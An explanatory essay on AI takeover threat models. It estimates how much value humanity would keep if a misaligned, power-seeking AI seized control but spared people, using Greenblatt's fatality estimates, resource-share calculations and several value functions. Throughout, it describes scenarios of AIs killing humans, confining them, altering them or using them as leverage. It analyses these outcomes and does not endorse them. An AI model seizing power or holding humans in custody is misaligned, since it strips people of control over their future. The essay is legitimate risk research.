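# How much value humanity would keep if a misaligned AI took over and spared it

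## What does it mean for a misaligned AI to spare humanity, and what is survival measured against?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control of human civilisation against their builders' wishes. Writers often treat takeover and human extinction as the same thing, and many expect the first to lead to the second. Some researchers doubt that it would. They think there is a fair chance that an AI with all the power would keep people alive, since it could do so while giving up almost nothing. People would then live in a world they no longer ran. How good or bad that would be is a separate question from how likely it is.

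An AI is *misaligned* when its goals seriously conflict with what its developers intended. The usual reason for expecting trouble from such a system, given in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), is that if it can plan and understands its situation, it has an incentive to gain and keep power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. *Takeover* has happened once misaligned AIs hold effectively all power over what Earth's civilisation does. Ryan Greenblatt uses the word in this sense in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). Greenblatt's definition excludes a dictator who rules through obedient AIs, since the dictator has not lost power to them. It also excludes futures in which AIs acquired their power by trading with humans and largely kept their side of the deals, and futures in which digital copies of human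 minds hold an appreciable part of the power.

*Sparing* humanity means that the AIs let at least some humans, or their descendants, go on living after a takeover. The survivors are in *custody*, meaning that they live at the discretion of AIs they cannot resist. Even a prosperous population on an untouched Earth would be in custody if the AIs could end the arrangement whenever they chose. *Disempowerment* is broader and means that humans lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, whether or not they survive.

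### Why an AI might let people live

Greenblatt starts with an AI that has effectively all the power and no reason to keep humans alive. In that case everyone would die, most likely as a by-product of industrial growth that boiled the oceans or dismantled the biosphere for energy and material. The AI would therefore need a motive to spare people, but that motive could be weak, because keeping them alive would use only a tiny fraction of what the AI stood to gain.

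The simplest reason a misaligned AI might spare humanity is that it cares about humans slightly. Training might leave it with some small regard for the people it learned from, alongside much stronger goals. A second possible reason is that others who care about humans would reward the AI for sparing them. It might one day meet an alien civilisation that would do so. It might also take part in acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do in return. Greenblatt concedes that most such parties might have better uses for their resources, but thinks a small minority willing to reward the AI could be enough.

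Humans might also be useful for a while, because an AI that has not yet secured its position may want human allies, and killing large numbers of people would make them harder to keep. It is unclear how long this motive would last. Nate Soares observes in *But why would the AI kill us?* that the horses that remain after losing their economic use are kept because some humans like having them. The remaining motive is caution. An AI might suspect that it is in a simulation or that a stronger party is watching, and treat humans well in case its treatment of them has consequences for itself. Greenblatt lists simulation among the forms of trade but says it is unclear how it would work out.

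A weak motive to keep humans alive could stop an AI from destroying them incidentally as its industry spread. It would probably do little if mass killing made the takeover easier or safer, or if the AI positively wanted people dead. Greenblatt gives three ways the motive could fail to protect people even from industrial growth: the AI is so impatient that it sees even a short delay as a serious loss, several AIs are racing one another and cannot coordinate, or the AI never gets round to acting on its slight wish to keep humans alive.

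Greenblatt gives rough estimates of these risks. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AI has a small motive to spare humanity and about 20% likely that small motives are not enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it has one and that it is enough. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive. After allowing for that, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial growth at 15%. An active wish to kill adds about 4%, and the takeover itself adds another 5% if industrial growth has not already caused extinction. In total, he estimates about a 25% chance of extinction given takeover. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected death toll across all cases is around half of those now living. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and the figures are judgements that are not based on data.

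Greenblatt's figures also depend on what he counts as death. He counts a person as dead if an AI changes them without informed consent into someone with wildly different preferences, or if it scans their brain and runs it as software when they would object on reflection. Extinction means that every human has died in this broad sense within 300 years because of the takeover. He would therefore count a world full of people whom the AI had rewired to adore it as extinction, although someone using the word "sparing" more loosely would say that billions had survived.

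In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the same companion, they object to the first motive because an AI could care a little about people in a great many ways, few of which would keep people alive and well. An AI that slightly preferred humans to get what they want might grant every wish within some small budget, with no safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. Greenblatt finds it plausible that an AI would care slightly about the actual interests of existing people, but Yudkowsky and Soares regard that as a narrow target that careless training would miss. Nobody has yet observed an AI of the relevant kind, so both sides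 argue from guesses about what training would produce.

### Survival and existential catastrophe

Even if Greenblatt were right about the odds, takeover might still be an intolerable outcome. Much of the literature on extreme risks uses the term *existential catastrophe* for futures in which people survive but nearly everything worth having is lost. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, quoted in Greaves (2023), *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second can happen without any deaths. Besides extinction, Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, recognises unrecoverable collapse, in which people survive without civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form".

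Custody could fall into either of Ord's non-extinction classes, collapse or dystopia, or into neither. A few thousand people in a shelter, with no prospect of rebuilding, would resemble a collapse. A large and miserable population under permanent AI rule would be a dystopia. Comfortable people who have lost only their say over the future are harder to classify, because their world may not be terrible. Any argument that it is a catastrophe has to rest on what humanity could otherwise have become.

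Carlsmith separates the two steps of that argument. In his six-premise case for concern about AI, the fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and the sixth is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. One could accept the fifth and reject the sixth. Carlsmith worries about humans losing power to systems that people have built and can no longer control, but he does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power.

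Yudkowsky and Soares make the same separation with a comparison. A friend is about to drink poison, and you shout that they will die, though it is possible that a brilliant doctor will save them and they will merely be paralysed from the neck down. Yudkowsky and Soares use this to defend the blunt title of their book, but the comparison also ranks survival under AI rule above death and far below health. A paralysed person may have a life well worth living, and we can't determine from the comparison alone whether humanity under AI rule would keep half of what it stood to have, a tenth, or a billionth.

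### A scale for what survival is worth

A ratio makes that question exact. Let *retained value*, R for short, be

R = (value if spared − value if extinct) / (value under human control − value if extinct)

Each "value" is the value of the whole future on that branch, averaged over the ways it might turn out. R is 0 for takeover with extinction and 1 for human control of the future. Suppose a theory of value gives the extinct future 20 units, the spared future 40 and the human-controlled future 120. Then R is (40 − 20) / (120 − 20), or 0.2, and custody keeps a fifth of what a takeover with extinction would destroy. Adding 1,000 units to all three values, or doubling all three, doesn't change R, because R depends only on the ratio of differences between the values. Nobody therefore has to decide which possible future has a value of exactly zero.

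Greaves measures catastrophes in much the same way. She takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that immediate, painless extinction would remove. On the definition she comes close to endorsing, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than some large fraction of that amount in expectation. If we replace her status quo with human control, and her painless extinction with takeover with extinction, the fraction that custody destroys is 1 − R, or 0.8 in the example. Greaves suggests a threshold of 90% but allows that 50% would also be reasonable, and the example is an existential catastrophe only at the lower threshold. It seems better to ask what R is than whether custody is an existential catastrophe, because the second answer depends on the threshold chosen.

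How much the dispute over extinction matters also depends on R. Extinction scores 0, so the expected value of a takeover on this scale is the chance of sparing multiplied by R. If R is 0.05, raising the chance of sparing from 10% to 90% raises the expected value from 0.005 to 0.045, and takeover still loses more than 95% of what was at stake. If R is 0.9, the same change raises it from 0.09 to 0.81. Greenblatt remarks that whether extinction after takeover is 10% or 90% likely should probably not change anyone's actions much, because survivors would have lost control and the future would probably be much less good anyway. Greenblatt is in effect assuming that R is low. Someone who expected R to be high should care a great deal about the chance of sparing.

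The lower end of the scale is a world without humans, but it still contains AIs, which may fill it with something of value. Greaves argues that replacement by another species, including an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the new species shares the intelligence and sentience that made humans matter. Even AIs that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. Suppose that in the earlier example the AIs would produce 50 extra units of value this way whether or not they spared anyone. The extinct future rises to 70 and the spared one to 90, while human control stays at 120, so R doubles to 0.4. The survivors are no better off than before, and R rises only because less value would be lost if humans went extinct. R makes sense only if human control is better than takeover with extinction, because the denominator would be negative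 if the AIs' own civilisation were worth more than a human-controlled one.

The upper end is the average value of a future under human control, which is lower than that of a perfect world because people may waste or misuse their future. Today's world is a third baseline, and comparing custody with it can give a quite different impression. If the world as it is now, continued indefinitely at its present size and standard of living, would score 25 units in the first example, custody at 40 would be well above it. An AI might cure diseases and end poverty, and many people now alive might reasonably prefer their new lives to their old ones. R would still be 0.2, meaning that most of the value would be lost, because the upper end includes everything humanity might go on to do under its own control, far beyond its present size and wealth.

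R can also fall below zero. If the spared future in the first example were worth 10 units instead of 40, R would be −0.1, and it would have been better if nobody had survived. Greenblatt allows that some people who remain alive could face outcomes as bad as death, or worse. For example, he mentions that an AI might harm humans, or threaten to, as leverage over another party that cares about them. On many theories of value, R would also be low without deliberate cruelty if people's lives contained more suffering than happiness. The longer such lives went on, the lower the total would go.

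R depends on five features of custody. The first is the survivors' *share*, the fraction they hold of all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use. This differs from what the AI gives up by sparing them, which might be only a brief delay. The second is how much autonomy they have within their share, from full self-government down to none. The third and fourth are whether the AI confines them and whether it alters their bodies and minds, either of which could spoil an otherwise comfortable life. The fifth is duration, because good treatment is worth far more, and bad treatment is far worse, if it lasts a billion years rather than a century.

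The last feature is the recovery chance, the probability that survivors later regain control of a large part of the future. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship with about a 1% chance of being overthrown, and she still counts its arrival as an existential catastrophe. If custody offered the same 1%, and recovery restored everything that had been at stake, that chance would add about 0.01 to R. This could be most of the total if the survivors' share were a billionth and value rose in proportion to resources. If the first few billion good lives counted for much more than later ones, the survivors' share would add more to R than the recovery chance.

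## How much of the reachable universe would humans be left with?

The amount an AI gives up to keep humans alive can differ from the amount the survivors receive by a factor of about 10²⁰. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use because of that delay. Leaving Earth intact would use more resources than moving everyone into shelters, though still probably less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might use closer to a trillionth, leaving aside whether the copies would be the same people.

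### Why a delay costs more than the Sun

Nearly all of what the AI would lose by sparing humanity comes from delay. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, and each year about one part in five billion (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) of the volume that we could still reach becomes permanently unreachable. Greenblatt's trillionth therefore corresponds to a delay of about two days. These fractions are small, but if there are 4 × 10²⁰ stars within reach, an AI that waits a year loses the equivalent of 80 billion of them.

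An AI that had already accepted a year's delay could give humanity the entire Sun and increase its losses by only one part in 80 billion. Greenblatt has made this point in discussion of the notes, provided that the AI is patient and doesn't especially value resources close to Earth. Such an AI would therefore save almost nothing by confining people to one planet. It could instead pause its expansion, move everyone into a shelter and then dismantle Earth. It would lose about as much as if it had given humans the Sun, but they would have nearly 500 trillion times less energy.

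### How small the shares are

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov expects humanity to get a tiny sliver of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies. He argues for counting matter because it would be the only thing still scarce for a mature superintelligence, which would have all the technology it could want. His figure comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which calculates how far coasting probes could ever get in an expanding universe. The probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light, but only 762 million at 80% and 116 million at 50%.

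Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, starting from 170 billion in the observable universe, and *A Map of the Universe* gives the same figure. Later estimates that include fainter galaxies put about 20 billion within reach, with the speed of light as the limit. Stars are a better unit than galaxies here because a faint galaxy may have few stars. Nesov's 4 billion galaxies, at 100 billion stars each, contain 4 × 10²⁰ stars. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, and other estimates go as high as 10²³. If very fast travel is possible, Nesov's total is probably too low, which would make the shares below too high.

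Earth catches about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. If there are 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, all as bright as the Sun, humans who hold only Earth have roughly 10⁻³⁰ of the reachable starlight. If probes are limited to half the speed of light, fewer stars are reachable and the share rises to about 4 × 10⁻²⁹. If there are 10²³ reachable stars, it falls to about 5 × 10⁻³³. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, which raises the share by perhaps a factor of ten or twenty. Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so the share measured by mass is larger, around 10⁻²⁶, but people could use most of that mass only by taking the planet apart.

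The table compares Earth with three other holdings, assuming the reachable universe has 4 × 10²⁰ stars as bright as the Sun. The figure for the shelter's power comes from *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, an essay by MIRI co-founder Yudkowsky. He notes that a human body runs on 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone's body. Growing food and lighting the shelter would take more, perhaps a hundred times as much, but the shelter would still be by far the smallest holding.

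| What humans hold | Power | Share of reachable starlight | What it costs the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shelter for 8 billion people | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | Well under 10⁻⁹, almost all from delay |
| Earth and its sunlight | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 10⁻³⁰ | Under 10⁻⁹, almost all from delay |
| The Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ W | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | As for Earth, plus 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A billionth of everything, or four galaxies | 1.5 × 10³⁸ W | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹, plus any delay |

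The claim that an AI would "spend a billionth of its resources on humans" could refer to any of these rows. If sparing Earth delays the AI by a year, also giving humans a true billionth of everything would mean the AI gives up about six times as much as it would by sparing Earth alone, while humans would hold about 10²¹ times as much. How much better off that would make them depends on how value grows with resources, and on some theories they would be hardly better off at all.

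Nesov argues that because this share is so small, humanity shouldn't hurry to build such AIs. He thinks it might do far better by waiting as long as a thousand years. At the present rate of loss, a human-controlled future would lose about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of its resources during a thousand-year wait. If an AI instead took custody of humanity and left it the whole Sun, humanity would keep only 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ of those resources.

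### Could the AI spare a little sunlight?

Some people who expect superintelligence to be harmless argue that the solar system is so big that AIs would have no use for Earth. Yudkowsky responds by comparing the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth to the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. That fraction comes to $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. Even if he gave money away at random, that would not help, since he could fund only about two billion different things at $77 each, and there are many more things than that to spend money on.

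This is a good reply to the claim that size alone would protect us. It is much weaker against Greenblatt, who thinks the AI might have a reason to spare people, and Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that Jeff Bezos had Apollo 11's engines raised from the seabed for the Smithsonian. Billionaires do sometimes pay for things that other people value, although those people don't get to choose what. Someone replied that there are too many ordinary good causes for anyone to fund them all, but that humanity as a whole is much more conspicuous than any one of them. I find that more persuasive than the analogy with a stranger asking for $77, but it still depends on what the AI notices and cares about.

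The $77 figure also applies to an AI that owns only one star. For an AI that owned 4 × 10²⁰ stars, Earth's sunlight would correspond to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ dollars of Arnault's fortune, and a year's delay would correspond to $34. The AI would therefore still lose only a tiny share of its wealth, but almost all of that loss would come from the delay rather than the sunlight.

Whether leaving Earth its sunlight would take as little of the Sun's energy as Yudkowsky suggests depends on how the collectors are arranged. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation could take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn half of it into mirrors orbiting the Sun at roughly Mercury's present distance. The mirrors' total area would equal that of a sphere around the Sun at that distance, so a complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark unless the builders left a gap.

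If the Sun were a point, the gap would need to cover only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sphere at any moment, the same fraction as before. But the Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and Earth receives light from the whole of its disc. A full supply of sunlight needs a gap wide enough for every straight line from the disc to Earth. Mercury's average distance is 38.7% of the way from the Sun to Earth, so the radius of the gap is

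0.613 × 696,000 km + 0.387 × 6,370 km ≈ 429,000 km,

where 696,000 km is the Sun's radius and 6,370 km is Earth's. A gap of that size covers about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, some 30,000 times as much as the point calculation gives.

The gap also has to follow Earth around its orbit. Mirrors could turn edge-on as they crossed the line between Earth and the Sun, or the builders could leave a band open all year. On a sphere with a radius of 57.9 million km, the band would extend 429,000 km on either side of Earth's orbital plane and take up 0.74% of the surface. If the Sun were a point, the band would take up only 0.004%. As a share of Arnault's fortune, the moving gap would be equivalent to about $2.3 million and the permanent band to nearly $1.3 billion.

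That would be a much larger favour, except that almost all the light passing through either gap misses Earth. The AI could catch this light with more mirrors beyond Earth's orbit, where they would cast no shadow on the planet. Its lasting loss of light would then fall back to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, though it would have to do some extra construction and keep the gap clear for as long as people needed it. So Yudkowsky's $77 is about right for an AI willing to build the outer mirrors. An AI that only wanted people to stay alive could avoid most of even that loss by moving them into a shelter.

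### Does slight caring mean a slight share?

A reader's comment on the Redwood Research notes gives a simple model of an AI that wants humans to stay alive but wants nothing more for them. The AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills. It values a star at 10 units if humans use it and 1,000 if the AI does. The AI would give up as many as 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people, but it would never give humans a star they didn't need to survive, because it would lose 990 units each time.

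With these numbers, the AI would not slow its expansion to save people, though the reader assumes it would. It would lose 80 billion stars by delaying a year, and it would give up only 8 million, the number lost in about 53 minutes. Even Greenblatt's trillionth for running people as software comes to 400 million stars, 50 times what the AI would give up. To accept a year's delay, the AI would have to value each living person at about ten stars, or a little under one star for a month's delay. Valuing people that much may or may not count as caring "slightly". The reader gives this motive only about a 1% chance in any case, and puts the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%, compared with Greenblatt's 85%.

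Other critics make the same objection without the numbers. They argue that the AI could do a great deal with a galaxy, even if that galaxy is a tiny fraction of what it could have. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. On this view, a weak preference for human survival would normally lose to whatever the AI liked better, unless the AI valued variety or got much less from each extra galaxy as its holdings grew.

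Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means an AI's willingness to give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for people, however large those resources turn out to be. He thinks humans often behave like this, and suggests that even someone with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to keep humans, who merely happened to be using some of the matter first. His critic thinks that caring in proportion to one's resources fits people, who have many competing motives, better than it fits an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success at tasks.

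A little algebra separates the two views. Let W be everything within the AI's reach and h the part it leaves to humans. Suppose the AI maximises

(1 − w) log(W − h) + w log h,

where w is the weight it gives to humans' resources. The best choice is h = wW. With w at a billionth, humans get four galaxies, and if W doubles then so does their holding. Now suppose the AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount and maximises (W − h) + vh, where v is the value it places on a unit in human hands compared with a unit in its own. For any v below 1 the best choice is h = 0. It makes no difference whether v is a billionth or 0.99.

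Nobody knows what form an AI's motives would take, and they might not resemble either. Greenblatt's reply is a stronger reason to expect humans to survive than to expect them to get a share of the universe. An AI willing to use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive might find that a month's delay was enough and keep the rest of that billionth. People would get all of it, about four galaxies, only if the AI cared how much they had. The same problem applies to the 30% chance Greenblatt gives to a large motive, which he defines as one worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A thousandth of the reachable galaxies is about 4 million, but the motive is to keep humans alive, and an AI could satisfy it completely with a shelter.

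Greenblatt imagines an AI that respects what existing people actually want. Such an AI would probably leave them more than a shelter. Most would want to stay on Earth, and the AI could also give them the rest of the solar system while giving up only a tiny share of the resources within its reach. It is much less clear whether it would give them other galaxies, since few people alive today have a settled wish for one, and the AI might want those galaxies itself.

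### What if the AI wanted something that humans produce?

An AI with no regard for people might leave them something because their work is useful to it. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, adapts economists' models of bandits and autocrats to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and Thompson asks which it would do as humans become weaker.

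He first considers the case where humans can still punish theft. The AI does best if it steals zinc unpunished and worst if it steals and is punished, so it will trade if it expects punishment. It should expect punishment only if humans would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating the theft. After a takeover nobody can punish the AI, so humans lose this protection.

Thompson next supposes that there are several AIs of equal strength, and that people can move from one AI's territory to another's. Each period, the local AI can take nearly everything, for a payoff of S, or skim a moderate amount, for a smaller payoff of T. If it takes nearly everything, people leave, and from then on it gets only s, which is smaller still. Let δ be the weight the AI gives to a payoff one period later, where a δ close to 1 means that it is very patient. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking nearly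 everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI holds back when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI skims as long as δ is at least two-thirds.

The same inequality applies when a single AI rules everyone and people cannot leave. People who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so an AI that takes too much now will have less to take later. Thompson describes taking a moderate share as a tax and compares the AI to a rational autocrat. An impatient ruler would take everything it could in every period, but he expects most superintelligences to be patient, because software that can be backed up has no natural lifespan.

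In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can protect themselves by producing just enough zinc for their own use, which leaves the AI little to steal. If it wants more, it has to give people something in advance. It will do so when β ≥ I/E, where E is its payoff from trade, I is its payoff from ignoring humans, and β is the weight it gives to goods that arrive later. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay at subsistence. Thompson also has to assume that the AI gains less from robbing people who have almost nothing than from leaving them alone, which he thinks is realistic because the AI could put the effort to better use elsewhere.

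Greenblatt points out that an AI too impatient to tolerate a month's delay would also gain less from a takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with humans. Some researchers hope to make AIs safer by giving them short time horizons, but Thompson warns that such an AI would take more from people if it did become powerful.

The weak point of Thompson's model is its assumption that the AI would want human output. He justifies this by comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI could mine zinc more efficiently than people, but its time might be worth more on other projects.

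In the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky gives an example of comparative advantage and explains why it offers so little protection. Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, it saves one hour and Sylvania saves five. The example assumes that the Sylvanians will go on existing and working, and it leaves out the possibility that Freedonia would do better still by taking their land. Horses could still do some useful work after cars arrived, but that work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

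In Thompson's model, an AI that seizes everything then receives only s, the little that ruined people still produce. In reality it would also have their land, ore and sunlight, and could run the mines with its own machines. Suppose it would then earn K each period. If K is larger than T, taking everything beats taxing however patient the AI is, because it earns more in the first period and in every later one. In the numerical example, replacing s = 10 with K = 50 is enough to make seizure the better choice at any level of patience.

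Thompson's model therefore seems most useful for a period when machines are still scarce and human labour is valuable. Nesov also thinks any chance of a larger share depends on what happens before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage. Even in that period, the tax in Thompson's model leaves people with only part of what they produce. Unless they already owned resources in space, they would be no better off than in the Earth row of the table.

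Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, and argues that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to find the money. But the AI loses nearly 7 billion stars if it delays by a month, and people who own one planet have nothing to offer that would make up for that. The payment would have to come from someone far richer, such as the aliens or distant trading partners in Greenblatt's account, and those buyers would decide whether humans got a shelter, a planet or something larger.

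## How much is a small share worth?

Humans who kept only Earth would have about 10⁻³⁰ of the starlight within reach. Whether they would have lost nearly everything depends on the *value function*, the rule for how the value of a future grows with the resources, people and time in it. If survivors lived as well and for as long as free people would, custody would differ from human control only in how much humans held. Even then, R for Earth could be anything from practically 0 to practically 1, depending on the value function.

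### If twice the resources are worth twice as much

According to total utilitarianism, the value of a future is the sum of all the well-being in it. Twice the resources can support about twice as many good lives, so on this theory value grows in proportion to resources, or *linearly*. If the AIs' own use of the universe is worth nothing, R equals the human share. For Custody, R is 10⁻³⁰ if people keep Earth and 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ if they keep the Sun.

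*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, could support about 10³⁸ human lives a century if minds were simulated on computers. The estimate assumes that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars and that each could power 10⁴² computing operations a second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, one star could run 10²⁵ minds. A more cautious estimate in the paper leaves out digital minds and allows 10 billion biological people per star.

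Humanity in custody would keep a larger share under the cautious estimate. Bostrom allows 10 billion people per star, which is close to Earth's present population of 8 billion. With 4 × 10²⁰ stars in reach, a human-controlled future would contain 4 × 10³⁰ people at a time, and 8 billion people in custody would be 2 × 10⁻²¹ of that. This share is 2 billion times larger than 10⁻³⁰ but still almost nothing.

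This result does not depend on utilitarianism. Bostrom points out that it also follows if good lives consist of relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty. It requires only that a good life is worth no less when many other people also have one or when it comes later.

The usual objection to linear value is that it makes tiny chances of enormous futures too important. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people in our solar system. They are at peace and free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and there is very little suffering among animals or digital minds. The paper compares a guarantee of that world with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. If the utopia uses all the Sun's power and value is linear, the gamble is about 4 × 10¹⁵ times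 as good as the guarantee. Most people would find it absurd to choose the gamble over the utopia, and just as absurd to choose it over very comfortable custody.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a partial reply in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*. They argue that a theory of value only ranks outcomes, so someone could accept the ranking while following a separate rule against reckless gambles. They concede that the ranking itself still seems wrong.

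They also mention that even a utilitarian might get less from each extra galaxy than from the last. If the most valuable thing a civilisation could do were to search for a source of infinite value, or to bargain with distant civilisations, it would try the most promising approaches first, and later ones would add less. Survivors with a small share might then achieve a good part of what was possible. But they would have to devote their share to a very unusual project, which most people given a planet would probably not do.

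### If each extra star is worth less than the last

Suppose instead that value grows with the logarithm of resources, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount. Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. Call this P₀, let P be the power that survivors hold, and let T be the 1.5 × 10⁴⁷ watts of all the stars within reach. Then

R = log(P/P₀) / log(T/P₀).

T is nearly 10³⁴ times P₀, and the sunlight reaching Earth is nearly 10⁴ times P₀. On a logarithmic scale, humanity would therefore keep about 12% of the value if the AI confined it to Earth, 39% if it had the Sun's full output, and 73% if it had a billionth of everything. Each tenfold cut in humanity's share removes only about three percentage points.

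These percentages are less reliable than they look, because they depend on an arbitrary zero point. An extinct humanity uses no power, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula works only if we give extinction the same value as some small civilisation. Setting the zero at P₀ treats extinction as equal to today's world continuing for ever. People in a shelter on 8 × 10¹¹ watts then score −4%, which implies that extinction would be better than their survival. If we set the zero at 100 watts, enough for one human body, the shelter rises to 22% and Earth to 34%.

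One fix is to use log(1 + P/P₀), which gives extinction a value of exactly zero. The shelter then scores 0.06%, and Earth still scores 12%. But P₀ now marks the point at which extra resources begin to matter much less, and there is no particular reason to set that point at today's energy use.

Value may not follow a logarithm at all. Money matters less to a person the more they have, but a civilisation with more resources could create more people instead of making the same people richer. Forethought objects that, if value were logarithmic, the value of one region would depend on what exists elsewhere. A thriving planet would be worth a great deal if humans had no other planet and almost nothing if they had a trillion, even if its inhabitants lived the same lives in both cases. A defender of the logarithmic view can answer that variety matters, and that the trillionth culture would probably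 resemble an earlier one. Bostrom allows for this, but argues that if some significant part of what matters keeps adding up without limit, the conclusion is much the same as on the linear view.

Forethought also objects that the logarithm has no upper limit, so in principle a small chance of enough resources could still outweigh any guarantee. This matters less in practice because the reachable universe is finite. With the zero at P₀, a guarantee of the Sun is worth swapping for a gamble on the whole reachable universe only if the chance of winning is at least 39%.

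Value might instead have a ceiling. A simple formula is V = P/(P + H), where H is the holding that gives half the maximum value. If H is a hundredth of Earth's sunlight, which is over 90 times humanity's present energy use, people who keep only Earth have 99% of the maximum. The table gives R for four holdings, again assuming that the AIs' activities are worth nothing.

| What humans hold | Linear | Logarithm, zero at today's energy use | Logarithm, zero at 100 W | Ceiling, half reached with Earth's sunlight | Ceiling, half reached with the Sun |
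|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shelter for 8 billion people | 5 × 10⁻³⁶ | −0.04 | 0.22 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Earth and its sunlight | 10⁻³⁰ | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun | 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.39 | 0.54 | Almost 1 | 0.5 |
| A billionth of everything | 10⁻⁹ | 0.73 | 0.80 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

If value has a ceiling, an AI that gives people the solar system instead of only Earth could reduce the loss from almost everything to half, or from half to almost nothing. Once the loss is close to zero, more resources add little. If value is proportional to resources, humanity keeps a negligible fraction of it whether it gets Earth or the whole solar system.

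It is hard to say what the ceiling applies to. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the natural choice is the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations beyond our reach. Anything humans do would then add very little to a huge total. A short enough piece of a curve is almost straight, so value would again be roughly linear across the range that humans can affect, and R would again be roughly equal to the share.

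R is high only if the ceiling applies just to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a theory can rank one option above another even when the second gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of total value. Someone might accept this implication, since people care what happens to their own civilisation whether or not distant aliens are doing well.

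If value has a ceiling, the way we count bad things also matters. Suppose we total the good and the bad separately, each with its own ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that a civilisation with 10²² stars could then lose half its value if one part in 10²² of its resources, about one star's worth, went to something bad, such as lives of suffering. On this view, one star's worth of good is enough to get halfway to the ceiling.

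This has an odd result when applied to custody. If a free humanity fills the universe with good things apart from one bad star system, it scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Survivors who use the Sun perfectly also score 0.5, so R is 1 if the AIs do nothing good or bad. If the AIs would create one star system's worth of bad things whether or not they spared anyone, extinction scores −0.5, custody scores 0, and R falls to 0.5. Custody does well in these examples mainly because a large human civilisation has more chances to go slightly wrong.

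We could instead subtract the bad from the good, then apply the ceiling to what remains. A few flaws would then do little harm, but Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a small change could matter more than seems right. If a million galaxies of good exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad, adding one happy solar system would take the whole from no better than extinction to nearly the best possible.

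### If only people who exist anyway count

On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is good or bad only because of how it affects particular people. Bostrom describes a version in which our obligations are mainly to people who are alive now or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, the trillions who might have lived in other galaxies lose nothing by never being born, so R doesn't have to fall in proportion to the human share.

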